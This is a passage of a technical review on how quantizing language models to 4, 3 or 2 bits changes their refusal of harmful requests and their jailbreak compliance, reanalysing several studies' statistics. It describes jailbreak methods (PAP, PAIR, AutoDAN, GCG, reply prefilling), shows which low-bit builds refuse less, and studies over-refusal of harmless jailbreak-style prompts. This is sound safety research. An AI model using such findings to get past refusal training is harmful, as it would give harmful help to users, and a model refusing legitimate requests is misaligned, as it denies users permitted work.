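At 4 bits, some increases and some decreases in compliance are clearly larger than noise. The clearest decrease is in Llama-3.2-3B, whose compliance on jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points. Only the original model gave a harmful reply on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy did on 13.

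Published rates can sometimes settle the question without the paired labels. If the original gave *A* unsafe replies and the copy gave *B*, then at most *A* + *B* prompts can have changed label, and a paired test can use that maximum as the worst case. On OpenSafetyMini, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave about 74 replies that the judge didn't label safe, and its AWQ copy gave about 112. Even if no prompt drew such a reply from both models, the *p*-value would be about 0.007. By this test, four of the six 4-bit builds that Kharinaev and colleagues made were less safe than their originals, the exceptions being QUIK on Llama and AWQ on Mistral. The calculation allows for chance differences between prompts but not for errors by the judge.

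In the main test of Qwen3-4B, the original model fulfilled 44 of 300 harmful requests (14.67%). The 8-bit copy fulfilled 40 (13.33%), the 4-bit AWQ copy 33 (11.00%), and the INT4 copy, made by plain rounding, 57 (19.00%). The rise from 44 to 57 would be significant only if no more than 37 labels changed between the original and the INT4 copy. The evidence for a difference between the two 4-bit copies is stronger, with a *p*-value of at most about 0.015 however many labels changed. The quantization method therefore matters here too, although choosing the widest gap after seeing the results makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

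Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the INT4 copy while developing an attack. Without the attack, the copy fulfilled 44.13% of 426 prompts and the original fulfilled 35.92%, a difference of 35 prompts. Both rates are far higher than in the first test because a different judge labelled the replies, but the copy was again less safe. On the remaining 24 prompts, which the team used to build the attack, the original fulfilled eight and the copy seven. Kaya found that compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 3.8 points (interval 1.8 to 6.0) in a plainly rounded 4-bit copy of a later Qwen3-4B release. A small increase in compliance therefore seems likely for plain rounding of this model, but not for AWQ.

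Some of the 20.9-point rise for the INT4 copy of Qwen3-1.7B may come from incoherent text that the judge misclassified as compliance. A check for repeated phrases marked 42% of the INT4 copy's replies as incoherent, up from 3% at full precision.

Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit AWQ lowered attack success or left it unchanged in seven of nine models. Nine tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that quantization makes models safer, but it counts against a general loss of safety. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model at full precision. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, which would be statistically significant even on 200 prompts. The study's 8-bit models used GPTQ instead of AWQ, so comparing its 8-bit and 4-bit results would mix the effects of method and bit width.

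Temperature had a larger effect on the stability of individual answers. The study's measure of decision instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even where average attack success changed only modestly. High temperature and quantization did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

English-only tests may understate how much 4-bit quantization reduces safety. *Critical Weight Protection* includes a test of harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. In Korean, 4-bit GPTQ lowered the share of safe replies by 6.8 to 8.4 points across the three models, compared with at most 2.4 points for the working 8-bit copies. In Arabic, GPTQ lowered it by 1.4 to 16.5 points, compared with at most 5.4 at 8 bits. The test doesn't count nonsensical replies as safe, so damaged language ability may explain part of these losses. The worst result came from the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B, whose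 accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions had also dropped from 76.5% to 34.7%.

### Larger models and models trained at 4 bits

All the models in the table have fewer than ten billion weights. There are no refusal results here for weight-quantized models with more than 30 billion weights, although some may exist. Kadadekar explicitly makes no claim about models with 13 or 70 billion weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and reports that no bit width was safe for all of them, but most of its evidence concerns rounding the key-value cache.

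Results are also missing for models trained natively at 4 bits. Their weights are limited to 4-bit values during training, so safety training can adapt to the rounding. These models have no ordinary full-precision original to serve as the baseline for the shift used throughout these studies, and converting their weights to 16 bits would only store the same values in a larger format. A developer could compare the finished model with a version saved before the 4-bit stage, but the difference would then include the effects of the extra training. Kaya's MXFP4 copies don't fill this gap because Kaya converted them from models trained at 16 bits.

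## What is lost below 4 bits: refusal or coherent text

A 2-bit model that no longer refuses harmful requests may give useful answers to them, which is a safety problem. It may instead be unable to write sensible text at all, which mainly makes the model worthless. A keyword judge counts both outcomes as compliance.

How safe a broken model appears can depend on the labels a test uses. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, classifiers gave the broken SmoothQuant copy of Gemma-7B an attack success rate of 100%. On another test in the study, which sorts replies to harmful requests into safe, unsafe and invalid, 99.8% of the copy's English replies were invalid and none were unsafe.

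### A small model that breaks at 4 bits

Some small models already refuse less and produce more incoherent text at 4 bits. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B and an INT4 copy, made by plain rounding, on 450 requests from SORRY-Bench. A language-model judge classified 56.67% of the requests as fulfilled by the original and 77.56% as fulfilled by the INT4 copy. The team also used a simple check that marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Incoherent replies rose from 3.11% for the original to 42% for the INT4 copy. When asked for an insult, for example, the INT4 copy got stuck in a loop about "insinuating".

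These two figures limit how many coherent harmful answers the INT4 copy can have given. If 42% of its replies were incoherent, at most 58% were coherent harmful answers. The minimum is 77.56 − 42 = 35.56%, which would be the case if the judge counted every incoherent reply as fulfilling the request. The table gives both limits for all four versions.

| Version | Judged fulfilled | Incoherent | Fulfilled and coherent |
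|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 56.67% | 3.11% | 53.6% to 56.7% |
| INT8 | 59.78% | 3.78% | 56.0% to 59.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 60.22% | 7.55% | 52.7% to 60.2% |
| INT4 | 77.56% | 42.00% | 35.6% to 58.0% |

According to the judge, the INT4 copy fulfilled 94 more requests than the original, but the number of coherent fulfilments rose by at most 20 and may have fallen. Broken text could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent increase in harmful answers, or for all of it if coherent fulfilments did not rise.

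This calculation assumes that the judge and the repetition check covered the same 450 replies. That is likely, since both results are for SORRY-Bench and have the same sample size, but the limits would not hold if the team generated a separate set of replies for each. The repetition check also misses nonsense that doesn't repeat itself, and it could flag a repetitive answer that is still useful.

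Even so, the model refused less often. The number of requests it left unfulfilled fell from 195 to 101. Among coherent replies, the original fulfilled at most 58.5% and the INT4 copy at least 61.3%. This small difference might arise because the two versions stayed coherent on different requests. But if most of the INT4 copy's broken replies were failed refusals, its coherent replies would have been mostly compliant. The published figures show fewer refusals, but not how many became usable harmful answers.

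A multiple-choice test could easily have missed the damage, because such tests often compare the probabilities a model gives to a few fixed answers and don't require it to write anything. On three of the four multiple-choice tests that Agnihotri and colleagues ran on Qwen3-1.7B, the INT4 copy scored within five points of the original, but its score for writing working code fell from 41.46% to 9.15%. In *Bielik-Q2-Sharp*, Prejzner (2026) found a similar split in 2-bit copies of a Polish model with 11 billion weights. Copies made with two methods that rotate the weights before rounding kept the model's multiple-choice scores but wrote incoherent text, while the copy made with QuIP# kept the scores and wrote coherent text.

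Neither 4-bit precision nor plain rounding is enough by itself to make text incoherent. The AWQ copy of Qwen3-1.7B gave few incoherent replies, and the larger Qwen3-4B followed instructions almost as well after plain rounding as before (82.33% versus 83.33%). On 300 requests designed to elicit deception, the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B complied with 53.67%, compared with 42.67% for the original. That copy was still coherent, so broken text is a poor explanation for its extra compliance.

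### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that a 2-bit model has a different problem from a 4-bit model, not a worse version of the same one. They attribute the 4-bit model's errors to "signal degradation", in which the model still computes the right thing but less precisely, and the 2-bit model's errors to "computation collapse", in which its components stop working and the information is lost in the early layers.

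The main experiments tested GPTQ builds of Llama-3.1-8B on simple facts, such as the capital of a country. Of 7,777 facts that the original model recalled, the 4-bit build got 2,116 wrong. In those cases the right answer had usually dropped only a few places in the model's ranking of possible next words. In the 2-bit build the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model produced common words and punctuation instead.

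The team then translated the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. When the 4-bit model failed, the right answer still emerged in the middle and later layers, but too weakly to become the model's output. The right answer never appeared at any layer of the 2-bit model.

A third experiment replaced some of a quantized model's activations with those of the original. If the rest of the model works, this should restore the right answer. At 4 bits, replacing the activations at the last word of the subject (the country's name, for instance) often did restore it. At 2 bits, it had almost no effect, which suggests that the later layers couldn't use the correct information.

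The damage at 2 bits also starts in the model's first layers. Zhou and colleagues tested facts that both the original model and the 4-bit build got right, rounding part of the model to 2 bits and leaving the rest at full precision. Accuracy fell from 100% to 65.5% when they rounded the first layer, to 41.7% with the first two, and to 2.5% with the first six.

Repairs worked only on the 4-bit builds, and the team concludes that the 2-bit builds would need retraining. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.25 bits, recovered 67.9% of the facts that the 4-bit build had lost. Also amplifying the predictions of the model's most confident layer raised that to 75.2%. Similar repairs recovered 64% to 81% in three other models of 7 to 9 billion weights.

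Zhou and colleagues tested factual recall, not refusal. If refusal behaves similarly, a model with a degraded signal could still recognise a harmful request but refuse it less reliably. Because it would still write coherent text, it could give real harmful answers to requests it used to refuse. A collapsed model could neither refuse nor help, so the greatest risk would lie in the range where a model is damaged but still works, rather than at the lowest bit width. Putting the original model's activations into a low-bit build while it responds to harmful requests would test this directly.

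Zhou and colleagues stress that neither failure is tied to a fixed bit width. Their 2-bit builds used GPTQ. Human labelers put only 6.28% of replies from the 2-bit QuIP# build of the same Llama model in the error category, so that build had clearly not collapsed. Qwen3-1.7B at INT4 is also hard to classify. It often wrote in loops but still did reasonably well on some multiple-choice tests, which a fully collapsed model could not do.

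Broken output takes different forms. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), which studied a preference for pandas that models can pick up in training, used HQQ, a method that rounds weights without sample text. Its 3-bit builds still answered but with distorted preferences, while its 2-bit builds gave answers that weren't words. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes 2-bit Qwen3 models that repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, before finishing their reasoning. A reply that stops before the final answer contains neither a refusal nor any help. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three models given tasks with tools all got much worse at low bit widths, but in different ways. At 3 bits, one failed mostly by fixating on a tool, and another showed no such pattern.

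### Why 3-bit results vary so much

At 3 bits, much depends on the model, the method and the task. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, a second study from the same group, tested 76 quantized builds on 11 benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and reasoning. They measured retention, the share of a model's above-chance score that survives quantization:

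retention = 100 × (quantized score − chance) / (original score − chance)

The table shows the average percentage retention for Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ. Values above 100 mean the quantized model did slightly better than the original.

| Bit width | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
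| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The two smallest models already lose a lot at 4 bits, which is consistent with the difference between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B in the SORRY-Bench tests. The larger models lose little at 3 bits, but being larger barely helps at 2 bits.

The quantization method and the task matter just as much. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B retained 39.3% of its original performance with plain rounding, 67.5% with GPTQ, 73.4% with AWQ and 88.5% with SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Qwen3-1.7B, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, retained 70.2% of its original performance on common-sense tasks but only 23.5% on reasoning tasks.

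To explain these differences, the study compares the strength of the original signal at each matrix with the error that rounding adds. In decibels, this signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = *M* + *S* − *N*

*M* is the size of the original weights relative to their rounding error. *S* is the strength of the signal that the task's activations produce with the original weights, and *N* is how strongly those activations bring out the error. Removing bits mainly lowers *M*, while the quantization method affects both *M* and *N*. Changing the task changes *S* and *N* but not *M*, because the weights and their errors stay the same. Of the three tasks compared, grade-school mathematics had the lowest ratio, mostly because of its high *N*.

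Errors also build up from layer to layer. If *R* is the error entering a layer, relative to the signal, the error leaving it is roughly *G* × *R* + *Q*, where *G* is the factor by which the layer amplifies or shrinks the incoming error and *Q* is the new error it adds. Over ten layers, a *G* of 1.1 would multiply an error by about 2.6, while a *G* of 0.95 would shrink it by 40%. In the 3-bit builds, the small Qwen3 models amplified the error throughout their middle layers, while the large ones mostly passed it on unchanged or slightly reduced it.

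None of the 11 benchmarks measures refusal, so these percentages aren't refusal rates. They are more useful as a guide to which builds can still write a competent answer. Under the formula, refusal also needn't decline at the same rate as other abilities, because harmful requests produce their own activations and so have their own *S* and *N*. The same rounding error could damage refusal more or less than it damages arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues did not measure *S* or *N* for harmful requests.

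### Decisions with narrow margins

In 2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reported that compressed models mostly change their answers where the margin was small before compression. The margin is the gap between the model's top two options, often measured as a difference in log-probability. For refusal, it could be the gap between a first word that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer.

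Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, so that an original margin *m* becomes about *c* × *m* + *b*, with *c* usually below one. Kaya notes that their study covers sixteen models and that the effect differs between kinds of decision.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this formula on a small model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text, and got a different result. The slope *c* stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while *b* fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3. The standard deviation of the random variation around the line grew from 0.14 at 8 bits to 1.30 at 4 and 2.47 at 3. Rounding changed 0.5% of decisions at 8 bits, 5.4% at 4 and 15.3% at 3.

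If the random variation follows a bell curve, these fits imply that a decision with an original margin of 4 would change about 0.3% of the time at 4 bits and 15% at 3 bits. With an original margin of 1, it would change about 33% of the time at 4 bits and 55% at 3 bits.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of models that score other models' replies, found that random noise alone was enough to describe the changes. Between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins less than twice the typical size of the noise. The studies disagree about whether margins shrink, shift or just become noisier, but in all of them the close decisions change most. Which decisions are close may depend more on the original model than on the quantization method, since *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods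 tend to damage the same inputs.

Narrow margins in the decision to refuse would explain why quantizing to 4 bits changes a model's decisions on disguised requests but mostly not on plain ones. They would also explain how refusals of plain requests could start to fail at 3 bits even if quantization doesn't damage refusal in particular. When a model refuses nearly every plain request, almost any changed decision is a lost refusal.

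The same noise affects every later word of the reply. A refusal depends heavily on its first few tokens, but a useful answer may need several hundred sensible choices in a row. Suppose each token had a 0.5% chance of sending the text off course for good. A ten-token refusal would avoid this 95% of the time, and a 200-token answer only 37%. Real models can recover from a bad word, so these numbers are only illustrative, but by this reasoning a heavily damaged model might still refuse after it can no longer give a long, useful answer.

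### Fluent answers that are wrong

Coherent text can still be useless. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether 27 models in GGUF formats, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, could use rare words in a sentence and, separately, define them. Heavily quantized models often wrote a fluent sentence with a word they could no longer define, and at Q2_K some gave confident but wrong definitions.

Q4_K_M caused no detectable damage in any model with at least one billion weights. At 3 bits, 22 files showed significant damage. Twelve of them used Q3_K_S, the smallest 3-bit variant and the only one on Kadadekar's GGUF ladder. Smaller models started to fail at higher bit widths.

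Such text would pass a repetition check, and a judge that looks only for an attempt to help would count it as compliance. If the same happens with harmful requests, a 2-bit model could answer more of them while giving less real help. Detecting this would require a judge that checks whether the instructions are correct, and none of the refusal studies here used one at 3 or 2 bits.

### The 3-bit and 2-bit results together

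The next table pools the refusal results for weight quantization below 4 bits. The "first loss" column gives the highest bit width at which a build lost at least ten points of refusal, which for some builds was 4 or 8 bits. The table also gives the loss at 2 bits in percentage points, where a minus sign means that refusal rose. Where Banterhearts has two figures, the first is from the keyword rule and the second is from the judge.

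| Source | Model | Method | First ten-point loss | Loss at 2 bits | Coherence of replies checked below 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | AWQ | 8 bits | 38.3 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, all fine-tuned | 8 bits | 36.6 to 81.7 | No |
| Banterhearts | Llama-3.2-1B | k-quants | 3 bits / none | 56.8 / 2.3 | No |
| Banterhearts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | k-quants | 2 bits / none | 50.0 / 8.9 | No |
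| Banterhearts | Phi-2 (2.7B) | k-quants | None / none | 3.6 / −9.1 | No |
| Banterhearts | Llama-3.2-3B | k-quants | 4 bits / none | −16.4 / 0.0 | No |
| Banterhearts | Mistral-7B | k-quants | 2 bits / none | 11.4 / 8.4 | No |
| Banterhearts | Qwen2.5-7B | k-quants | 2 bits / none | 12.3 / 3.7 | No |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | QuIP# | 2 bits (human labels) | 11.8 | Yes, by people |
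| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | AQLM | None | 4.0 | Not by people |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | QuIP# | 2 bits | 14.7 | Not by people |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | AQLM | None | 6.9 | Not by people |

The losses aren't directly comparable because the three studies used different prompts and measures. They also used different levels of compression, since a Q2_K build takes about one bit per weight more than a 2-bit AQLM build. Not every ten-point loss is a collapse in the sense used here. The table leaves out Hong and colleagues' 3-bit results because those measure toxicity rather than refusal.

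Only one row, the 2-bit QuIP# build, has human labels for broken text. Safe replies fell by 11.8 points in that build, with 6.1 points going to unsafe replies and 5.6 to errors. Roughly half of the apparent loss of safety was therefore harmful content, and the other half was broken text.

The two largest drops in keyword-counted refusals on the GGUF ladder seem to reflect general damage more than a specific loss of refusal. Both occurred in the two smallest models, and those builds also failed Kadadekar's check of text quality on ordinary tasks. The judge still counted most of their replies as refusals, but it had no label for nonsense. Size doesn't fully explain the drops, because Phi-2 lost few refusals on the pooled prompts and Llama-3.2-3B refused more often at 2 bits than at full precision.

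At 3 bits, real compliance is a more likely explanation for some of the lost refusals. For example, Chen and colleagues found that attack success rose 12.1 points between the 4-bit and 3-bit AWQ versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhou and colleagues found that a 3-bit AWQ version of Llama-2-7B kept 89.5% of its common-sense benchmark score and 60.9% of its reasoning score, so such a model can probably still write a coherent harmful answer. The two 3-bit versions may have used different settings, but reading a few hundred of the replies would show whether the model was complying or producing incoherent text.

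## Why some low-bit builds refuse more

Rounding can also push a model towards refusing, which is easiest to see on jailbreaks because full-precision models often answer them.

The clearest case is the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B that Kaya made by plain rounding. It complied with 34.8% of 400 WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original model. Kaya had predicted a drop after finding one of 14.5 percentage points on a separate set of 200 prompts. A 4-bit build in the MXFP4 format complied 16.0 points less often than the original, while the 8-bit build's compliance rate barely changed.

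The 4-bit build's compliance also fell on SORRY-Bench, by 5.0 points (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8). On 150 of the jailbreaks, it fell by 10.7 points whether Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens or at 384.

A low-bit build may refuse more often because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it declines more requests of every kind. It may also follow complicated prompts too poorly to carry them out, or the judge may misclassify broken or evasive text as refusal. The increase may also be due to chance.

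### Better recognition or more reluctance

A build that recognises harm better should refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Kaya therefore also tested the builds on XSTest's safe prompts, which are plainly worded, and on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

| Prompts | Measure | Full precision | 4-bit | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 562 harmful, plain | Complied | 6.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
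| 400 harmful, jailbreaks | Complied | 45.0% | 34.8% | 29.0% |
| 250 harmless, plain | Refused | 17.2% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| 210 harmless, jailbreak style | Refused | 9.5% | 15.2% | 14.3% |

The 4-bit build refused ordinary safe requests about as often as the original did (−0.4 points, interval −4.8 to +3.6), but it refused harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks more often (+5.7 points, interval +1.4 to +10.0). Kaya concludes that the build has not become safer, since some of the requests it now refuses are legitimate.

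One could object that compliance with harmful jailbreaks fell by more than 5.7 points, which might mean that recognition improved a little. But the two rates start from very different levels, so percentage points are a poor way to compare them. A standard alternative assumes that the model gives each prompt a score and refuses above some threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

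*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful prompts not answered) − *z*(share of harmless prompts refused)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A larger *d*′ means better recognition. For the jailbreak-style prompts, the original gives 0.13 + 1.31 = 1.44 and the 4-bit build gives 0.39 + 1.03 = 1.42. By this measure, the 4-bit build separates harmful from harmless prompts no better than before and simply has a lower threshold for refusing.

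The MXFP4 build scores 1.62, but with only 210 harmless prompts, a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. Its results on plain requests are more suggestive and make it the best candidate here for a build that became safer. It answered 8 of the 562 harmful requests, compared with 36 for the original, and refused only three more of the 250 safe ones than the original did. However, the harmful and safe prompts came from different collections, so they differ in more than harmfulness.

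Qwen3-4B moved in the opposite direction. In its 4-bit build, the refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell by 8.6 percentage points and the compliance rate on harmful ones rose by 3.8 points, although the second change was not significant after correction. In both models, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in the same style rose or fell together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar trade-off from steering models along their refusal directions.

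The evidence that Llama became more reluctant is fairly weak. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and its *p*-value of 0.017 is not corrected for the six such comparisons Kaya made, across two builds of each of three models. A Holm correction would raise the *p*-value to about 0.09.

### Failure to follow the prompt, and broken text

Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a role or answer inside a story. A model damaged by quantization might fail to do this and so appear to resist the jailbreak. Incoherent replies would also look like resistance in Kaya's test, because the compliance rate counts them as not complying.

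The best evidence against both explanations is a test in which Kaya started every reply with "Sure, here is". The 4-bit Llama then complied almost as often as the original (a difference of −1.3 points, interval −5.8 to +3.5). A model that could no longer follow the prompts or write coherently should still have complied less often. The drop in compliance seems to depend on how the model opens its own reply, which fits the evidence that refusal depends on the first few tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the supplied opening also made the original comply more often.

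Harder wording didn't clearly increase the drop either. SORRY-Bench includes each question in a basic form and in several linguistic rewrites, and the 4-bit build's shift differed by only 1.0 point between the basic questions and the rewrites (interval −5.6 to +7.9). The build also lost little of its ability to predict ordinary text, about a quarter as much as the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, whose compliance with the same jailbreaks barely changed.

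Kaya found one kind of broken output in an MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the build failed to stop and invented the user's next message. Neither 4-bit Llama build did this in 200 replies.

Evasive text is harder to rule out as an explanation because nobody labelled the jailbreak replies by hand. In the test where Kaya labelled replies, the judge missed many that opened like a refusal and then began to comply. If the 4-bit Llama wrote longer preambles than the original, the judge could have missed more of its compliance. Allowing longer replies should have reduced that error, but the drop was the same at 384 tokens.

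### Chance

Label noise can't explain the main result. Of the 67 labels that changed, 54 went from compliance to non-compliance. If rounding were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million tries. Kaya chose this model because it shifted so much on the first 200 prompts, but the 400 new prompts give a fair test of whether that shift was real.

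Which builds refuse more may still depend on chance, since other 4-bit builds of the same model showed no significant change, and random errors of the same size raised compliance in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Quantized Vicuna and tailored attacks

An earlier study found opposite changes on direct requests and jailbreaks. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, tested Vicuna-13B, an older open chat model, on 56 harmful questions covering seven topics at eight levels of severity. They put each question directly and also used several attacks:

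- PAP adds a persuasive argument, such as an appeal to authority.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request over several rounds.
- AutoDAN evolves a jailbreak prompt through repeated variation and selection.
- GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that human labelers judged successful. "Transferred" means the team developed the attack on the original model and then used it on the quantized one.

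| Prompt | Original | AWQ | AWQ, transferred | GPTQ, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 33.9 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 39.3 |
| PAP | 80.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 73.2 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 66.1 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The quantized models answered slightly more of the 56 direct questions than the original did. The original answered 19, the AWQ build 25 and the GPTQ build 22, so the increases could easily be due to chance.

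Much of the apparent resistance to jailbreaks arises because the attacks were developed on a different build. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG tailor their prompts to one model, and any change to its weights can make those prompts less effective. When Belkhiter and colleagues redeveloped the attacks on the AWQ build, they recovered about 70% of the lost success for PAIR, 75% for AutoDAN and 46% for GCG. This mismatch is unlikely to explain Llama's result, because WildJailbreak's prompts are not tailored to that model.

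Some resistance remained after the team redeveloped the attacks. PAIR succeeded on five fewer questions than on the original model and AutoDAN on four fewer, which could be chance. GCG succeeded on 15 fewer, and a paired test gives a *p*-value of at most about 0.003 however many labels changed. GCG's search may have worked less well on quantized weights, though, so the AWQ build isn't necessarily more likely to refuse.

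PAP is closer to Kaya's test. Its success rate fell by 13.1 points with AWQ and 7.2 with GPTQ. The AWQ results are identical in both columns, which suggests that the team reused the same prompts. If so, prompts tailored to a particular model can't explain the drop.

The study has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the quantized models recognised harm better or became more reluctant to answer in general. Belkhiter and colleagues report that the AWQ build's answers fell off more visibly as the questions became more harmful. This is consistent with better recognition, but there are only seven questions at each level of harm. The labels are also uncertain. For transferred GCG attacks on the AWQ build, a GPT judge found full compliance in 62.5% of replies, up from 41.1% for the original model, while the success rate judged by humans fell by half.

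### Rises that depend on the judge

None of the 45 quantized builds met Kadadekar's definition of "over-refusal", which requires refusal of harmful requests to rise by at least five points and text quality to fall by at least as much. The definition doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests.

The closest build was Llama-3.2-3B at Q3_K_S. Banterhearts lists a 3.9-point loss for it in BERTScore, the quality measure used for the classification. The build's refusal rate rose by 18.6 points, but only under the keyword rule, so it may simply have used more of the stock phrases that the rule detects.

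Phi-2 shows the reverse pattern at Q2_K, where refusal rose according to the judge but fell under the keyword rule. The judge counted 20 more refusals across 220 prompts. Even if as many labels changed as the rates allow, the *p*-value would be about 0.07, so chance is not the most likely explanation. However, the judge may have counted some broken text as refusal, and the pooled rates don't show whether the rise occurred on direct requests or on jailbreaks.

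One 4-bit build, Phi-2 at Q4_K_M, failed Kadadekar's screening because its score on a truthfulness test improved by 11 points, not because it refused more. According to Banterhearts, that test has 50 questions and a margin of error of about 14 points, so the improvement may be only noise.

### Signs of danger recognition inside the model

If low-bit builds refuse more because they recognise harm better, their internal activity might separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured this separation in six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They used 313 direct harmful requests (no jailbreaks) from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording.

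The team applied a "Jacobian lens" to each model's activations from just before its reply began. The lens estimates which words those activations make available for later output. The team counted the words related to refusal, risk and illegality. The safety score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

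At 8 bits, the score changed by at most 0.011 in any model. The table compares full precision with 4 bits for the four models without special safety edits or extra safety training.

| Model | Safety score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 95.8% → 96.2% | 14.7% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 38.3% → 40.3% | 4.1% → 3.1% |
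| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 70.6% → 72.8% | 2.8% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 75.4% → 78.9% | 4.1% → 3.7% |

All four models refused slightly more harmful requests at 4 bits, but none had a clearly better safety score, and Qwen3-1.7B's got worse. Refusals of harmless prompts changed by no more than a point. These results give little support to the idea that the models became better at recognizing harm or more reluctant to answer in general, and the increases could be due to chance. Even the largest increase, 11 refusals for Qwen3-8B, would be statistically significant only if no more than 25 labels changed in total.

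Prosvirnin and colleagues also counted words related to compliance, and at 4 bits these shifted towards harmful prompts in all four models. They note that polite refusals contain many of the same words, so a change in refusal style could account for part of the shift. They call increased compliance with dangerous prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models, but in their own behavioural results the share of harmful replies at 4 bits stayed level or fell in every model.

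Rounding to 4 bits seemed to improve recognition of harmful requests in one Qwen3-4B model that had been edited to remove its refusal direction. Its safety score rose from 0.593 to 0.679, and its harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. The researchers suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. The model still almost never refused outright, and this explanation would not apply to models without such an edit.

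### Telling a safer build from a more reluctant one

The 4-bit Llama's extra refusals of harmless requests appeared only on prompts that resembled jailbreaks, so XSTest alone would have missed them. Because a build can change on one style of prompt and not the other, a useful test needs both harmful and harmless prompts in each style, jailbreak-like and plain.

The original and the quantized build should answer the same prompts in the same software, and the judge should sort replies into compliance, refusal, and incoherent or off-task text. If incoherent replies account for the fall in compliance, the build is damaged. If refusals rise on harmful prompts and stay level on harmless ones, the build has become safer, at least for that style of request. If refusals rise on both and *d*′ (how well the build distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts) stays about the same, it has only become more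 reluctant to answer.

The harmless set must be large enough to show that refusals stayed level. If 10% of prompts switch between being refused and answered, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise requires about 310 prompts, roughly 100 more than Kaya used. Repeating the harmful prompts with the opening of the reply already supplied would then help to show whether the build can still carry out the requests it refuses.
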